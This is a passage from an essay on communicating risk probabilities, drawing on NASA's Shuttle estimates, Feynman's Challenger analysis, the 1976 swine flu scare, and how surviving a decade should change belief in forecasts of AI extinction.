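NASA did not entirely give up numerical risk estimates in the 1960s, although engineers often repeat a story that it did. In the story, a contractor calculated that the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home was below 5 percent, and NASA's leaders feared the harm this number would do if it became public. But according to Wellock, NASA was among the organisations that had developed fault-tree analysis by 1971, and Rasmussen's team credited it with some of their methods. NASA may still have kept such calculations out of its main decisions.

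If the contractor did produce that figure, the Apollo record refuted it. Six of the seven missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded, and the crew of the seventh came home safely. If each mission had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least six successes in seven would be about one in ten million. Repeated attempts can therefore disprove an alarming estimate as clearly as a reassuring one.

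The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lowest. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

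*Challenger* was lost on the Shuttle's 25th flight. The chance of losing a Shuttle by then was 0.025 percent by the managers' estimate and 22 percent by the engineers', which made the accident nearly 900 times as likely if the engineers were right. Someone who had been 99 percent sure that the managers were right, and had thought the engineers' estimate the only alternative, should have been only 10 percent sure after the accident.

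NASA lost two Shuttles in the programme's 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. It later used its experience to recalculate the risk of the early flights and arrived at roughly 1 in 10, so even the engineers had been too optimistic.

Neither the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 nor the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 looks exact. Rounding the managers' figure would have changed nothing, and a range would have helped only if it had spanned three orders of magnitude to include the engineers' figure. Feynman, who asked what caused management's "fantastic faith in the machinery", was criticizing the estimate's accuracy and the evidence behind it. His criticism would have applied equally if managers had simply called the Shuttle "extremely safe".

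### Swine flu and "a very real possibility"

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu. Scientists feared that the virus might resemble the 1918 flu virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. He said experts had advised him of "a very real possibility" of an epidemic, but gave no probability.

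The epidemic never came. More than 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by December, when the government halted the programme because some had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg then wrote a history of the affair for the department responsible. In *Reflections*, its closing chapter, they list agency reputations among the five matters that deserve further comment. They think the narrative already makes it obvious that Ford should not have been "out front".

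Of the three cases, only swine flu counts against blaming numbers for the loss of credibility. Officials lost public trust after a warning that contained no numbers, so more careful rounding could not have helped them. But the case is poor evidence about forecasts in general, because the vaccine's side effects would have angered people even if Ford had stated the odds perfectly. The same side effects would also have seemed acceptable if an epidemic had occurred.

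Ford's phrase, like the Joint Chiefs' "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs, left listeners to supply their own probability. Even the people who choose such a phrase can disagree about what it means. In 1951, American intelligence officials agreed to call an invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility", but the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20 to 80 percent, according to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology.

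A later flu scare suggests that the public may guess higher than experts do. In the autumn of 2005, when governments feared an avian flu pandemic, the epidemiologist Larry Brilliant brought together a group of public health experts. Most of them put the chance that the virus would start to spread efficiently between people within three years at around 10 percent, though a few gave much higher figures. A group of clever technology experts who knew little about flu gave higher probabilities than the health experts. They may have noticed how worried the health experts were and assumed that the danger was likely. But even a 10 percent chance was good reason to worry, because the health experts expected such a virus to kill about 15 percent of the people it infected.

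News coverage of avian flu left out the probability of a pandemic, so readers couldn't know that the most worried people in the field mostly expected it not to happen. When it didn't, some readers may have concluded that the experts had been wrong. People who warn of extinction by AI run the same risk if they express alarm without giving the odds.

### After the unlikely event

The closest laboratory parallel to these histories is the experiments by Jenkins and colleagues, in which forecasters who gave a number lost the least credibility after an unlikely event. The experiments compared words, single figures, narrow ranges, wide ranges and phrases that combined words with numbers. Ranges preserved credibility about as well as single figures, so Rasmussen's team could probably have given a much wider range without making the NRC look any worse after an accident.

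Jenkins (2018) proposes that an event seems less surprising after "a 20 percent chance" than after "unlikely" because the number makes people think about the event happening, while "unlikely" makes them think about it not happening. If this is right, "a very real possibility" makes listeners think about the epidemic happening, and they feel misled when none arrives. A number would have the same weakness, as Collins and Mandel found with their financial adviser, who lost credit for saying "20 percent" when the stock didn't rise.

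These results may not extend to the figures that NASA and the NRC gave. A fair-minded listener can forgive a forecaster who gave a 20 percent chance to an event that then happened. Listeners are less forgiving of an estimate of 1 in 100,000, and rightly so, because a single accident is strong evidence against it.

### Whether survival can refute a warning

The loss of *Challenger* and its crew showed that an estimate of the Shuttle's risk was too low. An extinction estimate can be tested only by survival, which is strong evidence against some figures and very weak evidence against others. The table compares several estimates with a rival one. For the Shuttle, the rival is the engineers' figure, and for AI it is a hypothetical sceptic's estimate of a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per decade.

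| Estimate | Outcome | Chance if the estimate is right | Chance if the rival is right | How strongly the outcome favours the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA managers: 1 in 100,000 per flight | Shuttle lost within 25 flights | 0.025% | 22% | 890 to 1 |
| Extinction: 10% in ten years | Survival | 90% | 99.9% | 1.1 to 1 |
| Extinction: 1 in 3 in ten years | Survival | 67% | 99.9% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Extinction: 99.9% in a hundred years | Survival | 0.1% | 99% | 990 to 1 |

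If humanity survives the century, Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent will have been about as wrong as the managers' estimate was. Survival would barely count against an estimate of 10 percent. Someone who starts out thinking Hubinger and the sceptic equally likely to be right, and treats Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" as exactly 10, should still give him a 47 percent chance of being right after ten uneventful years. Even five such decades in a row, each with its own 10 percent warning, would favour the sceptic by only 1.7 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that inflated small probabilities are hard to detect applies here, because nobody can repeat the decade a thousand times.

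After the swine flu programme, one winter without an epidemic was enough to make the warning look foolish, even though a single winter couldn't show whether the chance had been 2 percent or 40. Audiences are unlikely to work this out, so they could stop believing a 10 percent warning about AI long before the evidence justified it. Each predicted date that passed without a catastrophe would make the next warning easier to ignore.

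The Reactor Safety Study avoided this because it contained more than its headline number. Within four years an accident showed that Rasmussen's team had been right about small leaks, and engineers could use that finding whatever they thought of the 1 in 5 billion figure. The estimate of "more than 10 percent within the next decade" has no parts that can be checked separately, but Carlsmith's does. Well before his deadline of 2070, events will settle some of his premises, such as whether companies have strong reasons to build AI systems that make plans.
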